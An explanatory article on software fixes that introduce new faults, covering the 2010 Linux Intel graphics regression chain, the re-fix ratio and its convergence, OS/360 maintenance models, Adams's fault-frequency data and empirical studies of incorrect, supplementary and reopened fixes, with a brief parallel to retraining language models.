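# Fixes that introduce new failures in software maintenance and model training

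## What a faulty fix is and when repeated fixing converges

A fix to a program is faulty if it leaves part of the original fault in place or breaks something else. Such fixes are an ordinary part of software maintenance. Developers of language models meet the same problem when retraining a model to remove one unwanted behaviour produces another. Every faulty fix requires more fixing. Repeated fixing converges on a working system if this extra work shrinks from one round to the next; otherwise, it can continue indefinitely.

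### The Intel graphics faults of 2010

The Linux kernel contains drivers for Intel's graphics chips, which reach ordinary memory through a lookup table called the graphics translation table. The table's size differs from one chip family to another. Some PCs' start-up firmware failed to initialise this table, so *agp/intel-agp* (Woodhouse, December 2009) made the driver clear every entry at startup instead of only the part that Linux was going to use.

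On one older chip, the 915G, the driver now ran past the end of the table. Miguel Ojeda, who had such a chip, reckoned that the table held 32K entries and the driver was clearing 64K. Opening a web page could crash his display server, and sometimes the whole machine froze. In *Re: [PATCH] intel-agp.c*, an exchange with Morton (2010), Ojeda traced the crash to Woodhouse's change and confirmed that removing the change stopped it.

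Removing it would also have brought the firmware problem back, and the repair that followed in May was narrower. Wilson (2010), in *[PATCH] agp/intel*, made the driver determine the table's size by chip family. For the G33 family and later chips, the driver read the size from a control register. For earlier chips, it used the size of the aperture, the range of addresses through which the processor reaches graphics memory. The driver had previously assumed one megabyte for the G33 family, and that assumption had worked. On 25 June a user, Kees Cook, reported that a machine with a Q35 chipset, which belongs to the G33 family, hung as the graphics driver started. Cook (2010), in *Re: [Bug #16294]*, offered a one-line fix that restored the one-megabyte figure.

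A different patch went into the kernel. On 9 July Gardner (2010), in *agp/intel*, changed which bits of the control register the driver read. On 24 August Anisse Astier reported a kernel panic, a complete halt of the system, when the graphics driver loaded at boot. Four days later Vetter (2010), in *[PATCH] intel-gtt*, explained that Gardner's code interpreted the bits by the rules of a much older chip, so the driver most likely did not recognise them and fell back on its default of 512 kilobytes. Vetter wrote that the default "was probably the right thing for the boxes this was tested on". His patch read the size from another register, as the driver already did for later chips, and he checked the idea with a colleague first.

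That patch took days to write and months to deliver. On 4 October Wysocki (2010), in *Re: [Bug #16891]*, was still wondering who would merge it into the affected kernel version, and Kleen (2010), in *[PATCH] [137/223] intel-gtt*, sent it out for review for the long-term edition of that version on 13 December. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019), who open *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* with this case, count 290 days from the first report to the end of the chain. (They place the second fault on the older i830 chip, which appears in the title of Gardner's patch, but Cook's report and Gardner's own text put it on the Q35.) Vetter said in the bug reports that he would like to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix".

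### Faults, failures and the two ways a fix goes wrong

A *fault*, or bug, is a flaw in a program that can make it behave wrongly. A *failure* is the wrong behaviour. In Woodhouse's code, the fault was the upper limit of a loop, and the failure was a crashing display server. Every copy of that kernel had the fault, but machines without the older chip could run for years without failing. A *fix*, or patch, is a change meant to remove a known fault or an unwanted behaviour. A *follow-up fix* is a later fix that repairs an earlier one.

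An *incomplete fix* leaves some form of the original failure in place. A *regression* is something that worked before a change and fails after it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reporting regressions* defines the term more broadly, to include any practical use that ran fine on one version and runs worse on the next, even if it only becomes markedly slower. The kernel project's first rule is "We don't cause regressions."

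Gu, Barr and colleagues, in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, define the distinction using sets of inputs. The *coverage* of a fix is the set of bug-triggering inputs that the fixed program handles correctly. Its *disruption* is the set of other inputs on which the program now goes wrong because of the fix. An ideal fix covers every input that triggers the bug and disrupts no others. One fix is better than another only if it covers at least as much and disrupts no more, so two fixes can't be ranked if one covers more but also disrupts more.

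Their main example shows both kinds in turn. Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter, lacked support for a special method that should run whenever a program calls a method that does not exist. The first patch added this support but left out one kind of call, which its author admitted in a comment he did not know how to handle. The second patch handled that call too but failed the project's regression tests, which developers rerun after every change to check that earlier behaviour still holds. The third patch passed. The work took three months and came to fewer than 100 lines.

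Incomplete fixes and regressions need to be counted separately, partly because different checks catch them. A tester can find an incomplete fix by looking for more ways to trigger the old failure, but finding a regression requires checking everything else, which is a far larger search. The two also harm different users. An incomplete fix disappoints users who already had the problem, while a regression reaches users like Cook, whose machine had been working.

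Adding the two counts can also mislead, since one fix can both be incomplete and cause a regression. Astier's panic was a regression from the previous kernel release, and it also showed that Gardner's fix for reading the table's size on the G33 family was incomplete. Li and Paxson estimated, in an earlier study cited in *Security Fix Dynamics* (Beale, 2026), that about 7% of security patches were incomplete and 5% caused regressions. The share of faulty patches could therefore be anything from 7%, if every regression came from an incomplete patch, to 12%, if none did.

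### Why recorded counts are lower bounds

A follow-up fix is recorded only if someone notices the failure, traces it to the earlier fix and writes the connection down. Cook did all three. The record would not include a failure if the user had gone back to the old kernel without reporting it, and it does not include faults that nobody has hit yet.

Researchers miss more faulty fixes at the last step, when they count them. Bachmann, Bird and colleagues (2010) point out in *The Missing Links* that developers do not always record which of their changes are bug fixes, and the recorded links between bugs and fixes may be a biased sample. Gu and colleagues searched for faulty fixes among bugs that developers had closed and then reopened. They concede that this undercounts by an unknown amount, because a faulty fix does not always lead to a reopened bug. Beale counts a later kernel change as a follow-up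 only when it carries a tag that names the earlier one, and so misses untagged follow-ups. Each count also covers a limited period, so it misses later follow-ups. A low recorded rate can therefore result from good fixes, poor records or too short a study period.

### The re-fix ratio

The *re-fix ratio*, R, is the average number of follow-up fixes that one fix needs within a stated period. It includes follow-ups to both incomplete fixes and regressions, since both require work.

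Suppose a program has one fault. Removing it takes one fix. That fix needs R follow-ups on average, each of them needs R more, which makes R² in the second round, and so on. The expected total is

T = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …

To find the sum, stop after round n and call the total so far Tₙ. Multiplying Tₙ by R moves every term one place along, so subtracting the result from Tₙ cancels everything but the first term and the new last one:

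Tₙ − R·Tₙ = 1 − Rⁿ⁺¹, and therefore Tₙ = (1 − Rⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − R).

When R is below 1, Rⁿ⁺¹ shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, and the total approaches 1/(1 − R). When R equals 1, the series is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so every round brings as much work as the last. When R is above 1, each round brings more work than the one before. *Convergence*, in which each round of fixing leaves less to fix until nothing is left, therefore requires R to stay below 1.

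| R | Expected fixes per fault | Expected fixes for 1,000 faults | First round with fewer than 1 follow-up per 100 original faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.09 | 1,087 | 2nd |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1,250 | 3rd |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2,000 | 7th |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10,000 | 44th |

The lowest value is close to what Beale measured for the kernel over two years. At that level, faulty fixes add about 9% to the number of fixes needed. The total rises slowly at first and then very steeply. Raising R from 0.08 to 0.2 adds 163 fixes per thousand faults, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten thousand. A team whose ratio is gradually rising will therefore notice little extra work until the ratio is already high. The same formula gives the amount of code people have to write. If an average fix changes μ lines and follow-ups are about as large as the fixes they repair, Beale's expected total for one fault is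 μ/(1 − R) lines.

R is an average, and individual chains can differ widely from it. At R = 0.08, the expected number of second-round follow-ups is 0.08², or 64 for every 10,000 faults. The Intel chain reached that second round, since Gardner repaired Wilson's fix and Vetter repaired Gardner's. A project as large as the kernel will regularly produce such chains even when R is well below 1, so a bad chain is weak evidence about R. Beale treats repeated fixing as a branching process, a model also used to describe whether a family line dies out. If R is at or below 1, every chain eventually ends, although at exactly 1 the expected length is infinite. If R is above 1, some chains still end by luck, but others may never end.

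One limit of this arithmetic is that it counts faults without weighing their harm. The first Intel fault crashed a display server and sometimes froze the machine, and the third stopped a computer during boot, but each counts as one fault. If R were 0.5 and each new fault did twice the harm of the one before, the number of faults would halve every round but the expected harm per round would stay the same. Beale's measurements have the same limit because they count all fixes equally, whatever their severity.

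The formula also assumes that R stays constant. Suppose it starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 with every round. The expected number of follow-ups per initial fault falls from 0.5 to 0.3, then to 0.21, 0.17 and 0.15. It stays at 0.15 in the sixth round, when R reaches 1, and then grows. The first five rounds would look just like convergence. R also varies with the length of the period studied, because a longer period includes more follow-ups, and with the size of the fix. Beale found that large fixes have more follow-ups than small ones.

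R might rise with time because the simplest fix for a regression, reverting the change that caused it, can itself cause a regression if it is left too late. According to the Linux kernel documentation, other changes come to depend on the faulty one, and users' software then comes to depend on those changes, so after a few weeks reverting them all would break that software. Experience, however, tends to lower R. By the third attempt on the Intel table, Vetter had the chip's documentation, two failed approaches to learn from and a colleague's proposal for a third.

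### How developers change a language model

Developers commonly change a language model's behaviour after release in four ways. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. This adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that answers like the examples become more likely. In reinforcement learning, a *reward signal* scores the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A system prompt is a set of written instructions that the developer places before every conversation. A filter is a separate program that inspects requests or answers and blocks some of them. Prompts and filters don't change the weights, and a developer can usually withdraw them quickly. Training is harder to limit to one behaviour. Wilson could find the lines for the G33 in the driver's source code and see that his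 patch changed them. A model has no such lines for flattery or for refusing a dangerous request. These behaviours depend on very many weights acting together, and the same weights contribute to answers on unrelated subjects. Training that weakens one behaviour can therefore change others, and the developer will find out only if someone tries a prompt that reveals the change.

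## IBM's OS/360 and the cost of maintaining an old system

The best-known argument that the re-fix ratio rises as a program ages comes from OS/360, the operating system that IBM built in the 1960s for its System/360 mainframes. Frederick Brooks, who managed the project in 1964 and 1965, estimated in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that fixing a defect has a 20 to 50% chance of introducing another.

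Brooks gave two reasons why fixes introduce new defects. A defect usually shows up as a local failure even when it affects the whole system, so a programmer who repairs it with minimum effort will miss the distant effects. The programmer making the repair also usually didn't write the code, and is often a junior or a trainee. Brooks concluded that a team should in theory rerun all its earlier tests after every fix, which he called very costly.

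Brooks gives no source for the 20 to 50% in his endnotes, so it is best read as an experienced manager's estimate. He does credit Betty Campbell of MIT's Laboratory for Nuclear Science with the observation that bugs solved in earlier releases tend to reappear in a new one. The bug rate then falls for some months before climbing again. Campbell believed it climbs because users have learned enough to exercise the new features fully. Brooks's experienced friends were about evenly divided on whether the rate ever comes down again.

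Even at a re-fix ratio of 0.5, the top of Brooks's range, the process still converges. (His figure covers only new defects, so incomplete fixes would push the ratio higher.) But Brooks also claimed that sooner or later fixing "ceases to gain any ground", which requires the ratio to reach 1. For this claim he relied on Laszlo Belady and Meir Lehman's study of OS/360's releases.

### What the release records showed

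*A model of large program development* (Belady and Lehman, 1976) gives the fullest account of that study. Belady and Lehman had 21 sets of observations, one for each release analysed. They measured size in modules, the units of code from which programmers assembled the system, and knew how many modules the programmers had handled, meaning worked on in any way, for each release. Individual releases varied a great deal, but the averages were smooth. Size grew by about 200 modules per release, following the line 760 + 200n, where n is the release number. The share of all modules handled followed the curve 0.14 + 0.0012n².

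| Release | Size in modules | Share handled | Modules handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,760 | 17% | 299 |
| 10 | 2,760 | 26% | 718 |
| 20 | 4,760 | 62% | 2,951 |

Between releases 10 and 20, the work needed to add 200 modules roughly quadrupled. Programmers handled about 11 modules a day throughout the system's life, despite new tools and methods and changes in staffing. At that pace, release 10 would have taken about 65 days of work and release 20 about 270. If the trend continued, programmers would be handling every module by release 27, although Belady and Lehman warned that their formulas break down near that limit.

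A rising share of modules handled fits the idea that fixes were causing faults elsewhere in the system, but it does not prove it. The count does not separate modules changed for new features from modules repaired, so the share would also rise if new features required changes to more modules. Belady and Lehman called the measure "clearly inadequate" and used it because they had the data. They came closer to measuring the effect of fixes when they added the pace of work to the formula. For every ten more modules handled per day, the share handled for that release was eight percentage points higher. They took this to mean that hurried teams made more errors and tended to patch the symptoms of a fault without finding its cause, and people who had worked on the project agreed. They conceded that the correlation was not conclusive, and because they calculated both the pace and the share from the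 number of modules handled, the two would tend to rise together anyway.

After release 20, IBM had to split OS/360 into at least two independent systems, which it had not planned to do. Belady and Lehman blamed excessive growth. For most of its life, OS/360 had grown by at most about 400 modules per release, but three releases exceeded that. The first was so poor in quality that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two were badly delayed and performed disappointingly. The split is therefore better evidence that adding too much code at once causes harm than that repeated fixing does.

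They drew three laws from these records. The first is that a system in use keeps changing until it is cheaper to freeze it and build it again. The second is that a system's entropy, meaning its lack of structure, increases with time "unless specific work is executed to maintain or reduce it". The third is that a system's long-run growth is smooth, however erratic it looks from one release to the next. The second law is the one that bears on fixing, and its exception matters as much as the rule because it doesn't specify how much work would be enough.

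### The fault-penetration model

Belady and Lehman also built a model to show how maintenance could get harder even if the number of faults never rose. In each round, programmers remove some faults and introduce new ones in the process. The model separates leftover faults from new ones in every round, so each fault has a history.

In the simplest version, programmers introduce exactly as many faults as they remove. Suppose a system starts with 1,600 faults, all from the original design, and programmers remove half the faults of every class in each round.

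1. In the first round they remove 800 design faults and create 800 new ones. There are now two classes of 800: design faults that are still there, and faults that came from fixing design faults.
2. In the second round they remove 400 from each class and create 400 while working on each. That makes four classes of 400. Two come from the remaining design faults: those still left and those that the latest repairs to them created. The other two come from the first round's new faults in the same way.
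3. In the third round each of the four classes splits again, which makes eight classes of 200. One of the eight consists of faults that programmers created while repairing faults from the second round, which had themselves come from repairing faults from the first.

The total is still 1,600. If the starting point counts as stage 1, stage i has 2^(i−1) classes. This version has a re-fix ratio of exactly 1, but the doubling does not depend on that. With a ratio of 0.5, the top of Brooks's range, the system gets steadily better and the classes still double:

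| After round | Classes | Total faults, ratio 1 | Total faults, ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,600 | 900 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,600 | 675 |

Belady and Lehman used the number of classes as a measure of complexity. They reasoned that a programmer can't repair a fault safely without knowing how the surrounding code reached its present state, so each round of repairs leaves more to document and learn. They considered only faults that require coordinated changes in two or more parts of the system, where such knowledge matters most. They also assumed that programmers can't detect some faults until they have repaired others.

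The doubling, however, counts possible histories, and nobody measured it on OS/360. At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds produce 1,024 classes but leave only about 90 faults, so more than nine in ten classes would be empty. Belady and Lehman's count keeps rising even when fixes inject no faults, although every surviving fault would then belong to one class. The model reasonably explains why old code is hard to understand, but it gives no reason to expect the re-fix ratio to reach 1.

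A less famous model in the same paper shows how fixing can swallow all of a team's time while the ratio stays low. Let a team work h hours a week. Each hour of work introduces f errors, and each error takes a hours to repair. Belady and Lehman then assumed that larger systems receive more errors, at a rate of d errors a week for every module. With m modules, repairs take a(fh + dm) hours a week. Growth stops when that equals h, which happens at

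m = h(1 − af) / (ad).

With 1,000 hours of work a week, 0.02 errors per hour of work, ten hours per repair and 0.01 errors a week per module, the limit is 8,000 modules. Each hour of work creates only 0.2 hours of later repairs, well within the range that converges, but a system of 8,000 modules is so large that errors still appear as fast as the team can repair them. If the manager then halves the team, the limit drops to 4,000 modules, half the system's size, and errors accumulate.

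### When a fix costs more than the fault

All of these calculations count faults. In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published a study of the company's service records showing how often each fault made a program fail. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) reports from his data that the most troublesome faults in stable IBM products caused a failure about once in 18 months, and the rarest less than once in 5,000 years. More than half of all faults had over 1,500 years between failures. Removing more than 60% of the faults could reduce the failure rate by less than 3%. According to the software researcher Les Hatton, about 2% of the faults in Adams's data caused most of the observed failures, while a third caused failures so rarely that for practical purposes they never did.

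(Nobody ran a program for 5,000 years, of course. These are average times for one installation, and a fault that rare would still turn up about once a year among 5,000 customers. So a software company can go on receiving reports of new faults long after most customers have stopped having trouble.)

This changes the test for whether a fix is worth making. Suppose a fault causes λ failures a year, and that fixing it has a probability p of introducing a new fault, which on average will cause ν failures a year. The fix removes λ and adds pν, so it lowers the failure rate only if

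λ > pν.

An incomplete fix removes only part of λ, which makes the condition harder to meet. The inequality also leaves out the cost of preparing, distributing and installing the fix.

The figure for p that writers usually credit to Adams is second-hand. Mills (1993), in *Zero-Defect Software*, wrote that fixing a fault found in debugging leads to a new one "at least 15% of the time", and cited a 1980 paper by Adams, not the 1984 study. Later books widened this to 15 to 50% and still credited Adams, though the upper end matches Brooks's figure. The 15% is still usable as a low value.

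The value of ν is harder to know. Suppose new faults resemble Adams's old ones: 2% of them cause a failure every 18 months and the other 98% cause one every 1,500 years. The average new fault would then cause about 0.014 failures a year. Multiplied by 0.15, that gives 0.0021, or one failure in roughly 480 years. Any fault that causes failures less often than that is better left alone. A fix for an 18-month fault removes far more failures than it adds, whereas a fix for a 1,500-year fault adds about three times as many as it removes.

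Suppose a company fixes 1,000 of these 1,500-year faults, which together caused 0.67 failures a year at each installation. The fixes leave about 150 new faults, which cause 2.1 failures a year. The failure rate has tripled even though the number of faults has fallen by 85%. Nearly all of the new failures come from three of the 150 faults, each of which causes a failure every 18 months. Users find and report such frequent faults first, so a second round of fixing would probably eliminate most of the new failures, but users would have experienced some in the meantime.

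The result depends heavily on how bad the new faults are. If each caused a failure only once in 1,500 years, fixing rare faults would still be worthwhile. Richard Linger, in *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* (1993), wrote, without giving counts, that the worst errors in a product usually came from fixes to other errors, which would make ν larger than in this example.

IBM customers could install a fix preventively, before they had met the fault, or wait until the fault caused them trouble. Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive fixing came from a fairly small number of frequent faults, which users discover early in a product's life. For most faults discovered after some hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical customer would do better to wait.

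IBM now sorts its fixes by urgency. *Planning your fix management strategy*, its guide for users of the IBM i operating system, gives a sample schedule in which customers install the most urgent fixes weekly and the large cumulative packages monthly, or quarterly if the system is stable. That is more preventive fixing than Adams favoured for old code. One good reason for it is that Adams treated failures as random events, but an attacker who learns of a security fault can trigger it at will. A fault that would cause a failure by accident once in 5,000 years may therefore be worth fixing the same day.

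### Products that never settled

Some programs seem to have stopped improving. Linger wrote that it was "not unusual" for products to reach a steady state in which programmers introduced new errors as fast as they fixed old ones, which is a re-fix ratio of 1. Mills described a compiler for the language PL/I that more than 50 programmers worked on for over two years. The developer never released it because nobody could get it debugged. An airline reservation system took even more effort and ended the same way.

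Neither writer published a record of the fixes, so readers can't tell whether the ratio reached 1 or the teams ran out of time and money first. Both writers also had a reason to portray ordinary debugging as hopeless, because they advocated Cleanroom, a method developed at IBM in which programmers check their code by mathematical argument and a separate team is the first to run it.

Cleanroom included a way to check whether fixes were making a program more reliable without counting faults. Mills and colleagues treated each corrected version as a new product that might be better or worse than the last. They modelled its average time between failures as M·gᶜ, where M is the starting value, c is the number of changes and each change multiplies the time by g. If g is 1.05, the time between failures doubles after about 14 changes. If g is below 1, the fixes are making the program less reliable,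 however many faults they remove. A team needs realistic tests to estimate g, and faults that cause a failure once in 1,500 years will hardly affect the estimate.

### Software aging and technical debt

In 1994 the computer scientist David Parnas named this decline *software aging*. He wrote that a program ages when its owners fail to update it as users' needs change, and also when people who do not understand its original design modify it, which he called "ignorant surgery". After enough of these changes, neither the original designers nor the later programmers understand the code. Parnas wrote that in some observed cases each correction introduced more than one error on average, and that owners of such products often had to abandon them or stop repairing them. His remedies included designing for change, keeping documentation and having colleagues review designs.

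*Technical debt* is a related problem that teams take on more deliberately. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with debt in 1992. A team that ships code it knows to be imperfect saves time at first, but every later change takes extra work, like interest on a loan, until the team rewrites the code. Belady and Lehman had already modelled much the same trade-off. They divided a fixed budget among new work, clean-up and the extra work caused by complexity that had built up when clean-up was neglected. In their simulations, managers neglected clean-up until progress slowed alarmingly, spent heavily on it for a while, and then cut back again. Complexity still rose in the long run despite these periods of clean-up.

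The effects of technical debt are easier to survey than to measure. In a small study by Terese Besker, Antonio Martini and Jan Bosch (2018), 43 developers reported regularly on their working time and estimated that they wasted 23% of it on average because of technical debt. They also said that existing debt often forced them to take on more. At Google, Ciera Jaspan and Collin Green (2023) tried to predict engineers' complaints about technical debt from 117 measurements of the code and the work on it, but their models explained less than 1% of the variation. Engineers evidently notice problems that the usual metrics don't capture. Neither study measured how often fixes fail, so they don't show whether debt raises the re-fix ratio.

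### Whether decay is inevitable

Open-source projects, whose whole history is public, let researchers test the laws outside IBM. Ayelet Israeli and Dror Feitelson (2010) examined 810 versions of the Linux kernel from 14 years. They found support for the laws about growth and stability, but average complexity, measured by the number of separate paths through each function (a small named piece of a program), fell over time. Most of the fall came from the many small functions that developers had added, so the old, tangled ones had not necessarily improved. Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu (2000) had found that Linux was growing faster and faster, whereas Belady and Lehman expected the growth of an aging system to slow down unless someone restructured it.

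These results refute Brooks's stronger reading of the law of increasing entropy, in which even the most skilful maintenance only delays a program's decline into "unfixable obsolescence". They do not refute the law itself, because it makes an exception for deliberate clean-up, and a defender can attribute almost any fall in complexity to that work. Later evidence from IBM and Linux also fits Brooks's view poorly. In the eight years to the mid-1980s, IBM's large operating systems nearly doubled in size, while the total number of reported defects fell by nearly 20%. In the Linux kernel, by then more than 25 years old, the re-fix ratio stayed flat from 2018 to 2023.

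## How often fixes were wrong in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial system

Brooks gave no data for his estimate that 20 to 50% of fixes introduce a new defect. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) measured how often fixes were wrong in three open-source operating systems, Linux, FreeBSD and OpenSolaris, and in a commercial one that had been in development for 12 years. At least 14.8 to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect.

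The researchers sampled only fixes for faults found after release. These faults had survived the developers' own testing, so they are probably harder to fix than average. The count also includes only incorrect fixes that affected end users. It leaves out faulty fixes that developers caught before they reached users, and those whose failures no user had yet run into, which is one reason to read the result as a minimum.

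If every incorrect fix needs one follow-up, and follow-ups are wrong as often as first fixes, these rates give a re-fix ratio of about 0.15 to 0.24, or an average of 1.17 to 1.32 fixes per fault. Brooks's 20 to 50% gives 1.25 to 2 fixes per fault, so the ranges overlap only slightly, even though Brooks excluded incomplete fixes.

Almost half of the incorrect fixes could cause crashes, hangs, data corruption or security problems, according to *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the study. So roughly 7 to 12 of every 100 fixes created or left behind a serious problem. Users may still have been better off with the fixes, because many of the original faults were presumably serious too, and a serious failure may be rare.

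Concurrency faults were the hardest to fix, and 39% of the fixes for them were incorrect. These faults involve threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share memory. The program fails only when the threads' steps interleave in an order the programmer did not foresee. *VeriFix* (2025), which presents a tool for checking such fixes, cites earlier studies in which nearly 70% were wrong at the first try. Developers may catch some bad first tries before release, which could explain part of the difference between the two figures. Even if 70% of fixes led to another fix, the process would eventually end, but it would take an average of 3.3 fixes per fault.

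### A lock that cures a race and causes a deadlock

Suppose a program saves blocks of data to a disk, counts them, and occasionally writes the count to a log on the same disk. It uses locks to keep its threads from interfering with each other. Only one thread can hold a lock at a time, and any other thread that tries to take it has to wait. The program has one lock for the disk and another, called stats, for the count.

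```
save():                        report():
    lock(disk)                     lock(stats)
    write the block                n = count
    count = count + 1              count = 0
    unlock(disk)                   lock(disk)
                                   write n to the log
                                   unlock(disk)
                                   unlock(stats)
```

The fault is in `save()`, which changes the count without holding the stats lock. This allows a *data race*, in which two threads use the same memory at the same time, at least one of them changes it, and nothing controls the order. For example, one thread running `save()` reads a count of 41 and is about to store 42. Before it does, another thread starts `report()`, copies 41 for the log and sets the count to zero. The first thread then stores 42, so the next report will include 41 blocks that are already in the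 log.

The obvious fix is to take the stats lock around the addition:

```
save():
    lock(disk)
    write the block
    lock(stats)          # added
    count = count + 1
    unlock(stats)        # added
    unlock(disk)
```

The count is now always right, but the program can freeze:

1. Thread A runs `save()` and takes the disk lock.
2. Thread B runs `report()` and takes the stats lock.
3. A asks for the stats lock and waits for B to release it.
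4. B asks for the disk lock and waits for A to release it.

The fix removed the original failure but caused a much worse one, a *deadlock*, in which each thread waits for a lock that another holds, so none of them can continue. Any other thread that needs the disk will then stop too.

Ordinary testing would probably miss this deadlock. According to *VeriFix*, developers typically test a concurrency fix only with the inputs that exposed the original fault, and this fix would pass that test. Running both functions many times might not help either, because the deadlock occurs only if both threads take their first lock before either tries to take its second, and that timing may never occur in a test. *VeriFix* includes an incorrect fix that went undiscovered for two years.

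A better fix moves the addition below `unlock(disk)`, so that `save()` never holds both locks. If a report runs between the unlock and the addition, it leaves out the new block, and the next report includes it. The developers of CockroachDB, a database, fixed a real deadlock in much the same way. According to notes in the test suite of the programming language Go, two threads were taking the same pair of locks in opposite orders, and the developers rearranged the code to release one lock before taking the other. Costea, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), who work on automatic repair of concurrency faults, write that removing a data race not uncommonly introduces a potential deadlock.

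### Fixes by developers new to the code

In the four operating systems, 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never touched the files involved. Yin and colleagues concluded that the people who wrote and reviewed incorrect fixes usually did not know the code well enough. The percentage alone is weak evidence for this, because it has to be compared with the share of all fixes that came from such developers.

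Suppose 200 of 1,000 fixes are incorrect, and developers new to the files wrote 54 of the incorrect ones, or 27%. If these newcomers wrote 100 of the 1,000 fixes, 54% of their fixes were wrong, compared with 16% of everyone else's. If they wrote 270, both groups got 20% wrong, and knowing the files made no difference. In his dissertation, *Characterizing system failures in commercial and open source systems*, Yin (2012) concluded more cautiously that inadequate knowledge "may increase the chance of incorrect fixes".

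Newcomers may also get different kinds of faults to fix. Schulte and three co-authors (2023) point out that studies of how faults enter software typically report correlations without accounting for such outside factors. Familiarity may also have drawbacks. *An Empirical Study on Real Bug Fixes from Solidity Smart Contract Projects* (2022) cites a finding that developers may fix their own faults faster but are more likely to introduce future faults in the process.

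The blog post on the study gives two other reasons for incorrect fixes. Tight deadlines leave developers and testers no time to look for side effects. They also focus on the reported problem, and developers often don't check whether other code needs the same fix.

### Supplementary patches

Judging whether a fix was correct takes expertise and time. It is easier to check whether a bug was fixed more than once, as Park, Kim and colleagues (2012) did in *An empirical study of supplementary bug fixes*. Developers often put the bug report's number in the message that accompanies a fix, so the researchers looked for numbers that appeared in more than one change. They called the later changes supplementary fixes. In Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser, and two parts of Eclipse, a set of programming tools, between 22.5% and 32.8% of the bugs had supplementary fixes. Typical causes were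 forgetting to copy a change to other places that needed it, getting a condition wrong, and restructuring code only partway.

An, Khomh and Adams (2014), in *Supplementary Bug Fixes vs. Re-opened Bugs*, repeated the count on five projects with a more thorough search. They found 23.8% for Mozilla, compared with 32.8% in the earlier count, and 26.9% for Eclipse's JDT component, compared with 22.5%. The lowest figure was 10.3%, for the browser engine WebKit, at least partly because many messages there cited an earlier change by a revision number that the search could not match to a bug report.

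A supplementary fix may not repair anything. In October 2008 a Mozilla developer changed the project's build system, which turns source code into a working program, so that it could process some directories in parallel. More than a year later, a second change under the same number extended this to other parts of the build. A third change followed three days later, labelled "bustage fix", Mozilla's term for repairing a broken build. The method counts the second and third changes as supplementary fixes, but only the third was clearly a repair. Developers also deliver some fixes in instalments. In all five projects, at least 86% of bugs took no more than a day from the first change to the last.

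The totals still allow a rough estimate of the re-fix ratio, R. Mozilla's developers made 41,227 changes for 27,349 bugs, an average of 1.51. The expected number of fixes per fault is 1/(1 − R), so R = 1 − 1/1.51, or about 0.34. The same calculation gives 0.12 for WebKit and 0.37 for Eclipse's SWT component, the highest of the five. The estimates count any instalments of a fix as repairs, which makes them too high, but they also miss any follow-ups that developers filed under new bug numbers, which makes them too low. It would take a great many missed follow-ups to raise any of the estimates to 1.

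However, the chance that a bug needs another change rises with each change. About 24% of Mozilla's bugs needed a second change. Of those, 43% needed a third, and of those, 52% needed a fourth. The other four projects show a similar rise. The most likely reason is that easy bugs are fixed in one change, leaving the hard ones, although later changes may also be riskier. Either way, a third attempt at fixing a bug is more likely to fail than the project's average suggests.

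### Reopened bug reports

A reopened bug report may also be a sign of a faulty fix. Zimmermann, Nagappan and colleagues (2012), in *Characterizing and Predicting Which Bugs Get Reopened*, studied why bug reports were reopened at Microsoft. In 2009 they surveyed the 1,773 employees who had handled the most Windows Vista bugs and received 358 answers. They identified six causes from the answers, checked them against 20 reopened reports, and then analysed the bug databases of Vista and Windows 7.

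Of the six causes of reopened reports, only regressions, in which a fault that developers had fixed came back, consisted mainly of faulty fixes. The largest cause was difficulty reproducing the fault. A developer would try the steps in the report, see nothing wrong and close it, and someone would reopen it when better instructions arrived. People also reopened reports when the originals had lacked information, when developers had misunderstood the underlying cause, or when the bug became more important, for instance because a vice president or a large customer ran into it. The sixth cause was the process. Testers would reopen a report because the fix had not yet reached the version they were testing, and one respondent wrote that "this happens all the time".

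The study doesn't give a percentage of faulty fixes because Microsoft kept the overall rates confidential. Bugs found by customers were 1.33 times as likely to be reopened as the average Vista bug, and bugs found by code analysis tools were about half as likely. Vista bugs first assigned to someone in a different country from the reporter were 1.52 times as likely to be reopened as those first assigned to the reporter. For Windows 7, they were only 1.14 times as likely.

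Gu and colleagues read the comments on reopened bug reports in three open-source Java projects to separate faulty fixes from other reasons for reopening. Faulty fixes accounted for 66% of the reopenings in Ant, 73% in AspectJ and 80% in Rhino. But developers had reopened only 4 to 7.25% of all reports, so the faulty fixes found this way come to about 3 to 5% of all bugs. Gu and colleagues emphasise a figure of 9%, which covers the whole Apache database and includes 1,977 faulty fixes plus 830 duplicate reports of them. The duplicates are not additional faulty fixes, and without them the share is 6.3%.

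An and colleagues found that between 33 and 57.5% of reopened bugs had only one change. They had expected every reopened bug to have at least two, one before the reopening and one after. Many of the bugs with one change were reports that developers had closed without changing any code, because they thought the bug was a duplicate, impossible to reproduce, not worth fixing or not a bug.

In Mozilla, 7% of bugs were both reopened and fixed more than once, while 27% showed at least one of these signs of a faulty fix. The true share of faulty fixes may fall outside that range, because some teams open a new report for every new problem. One Microsoft respondent wanted a bug to count as finished once a developer had submitted a fix, with any remaining problems going in a new report. A project that followed this rule would have almost no reopened bugs, even if many of its fixes were faulty.

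### Why the estimates differ

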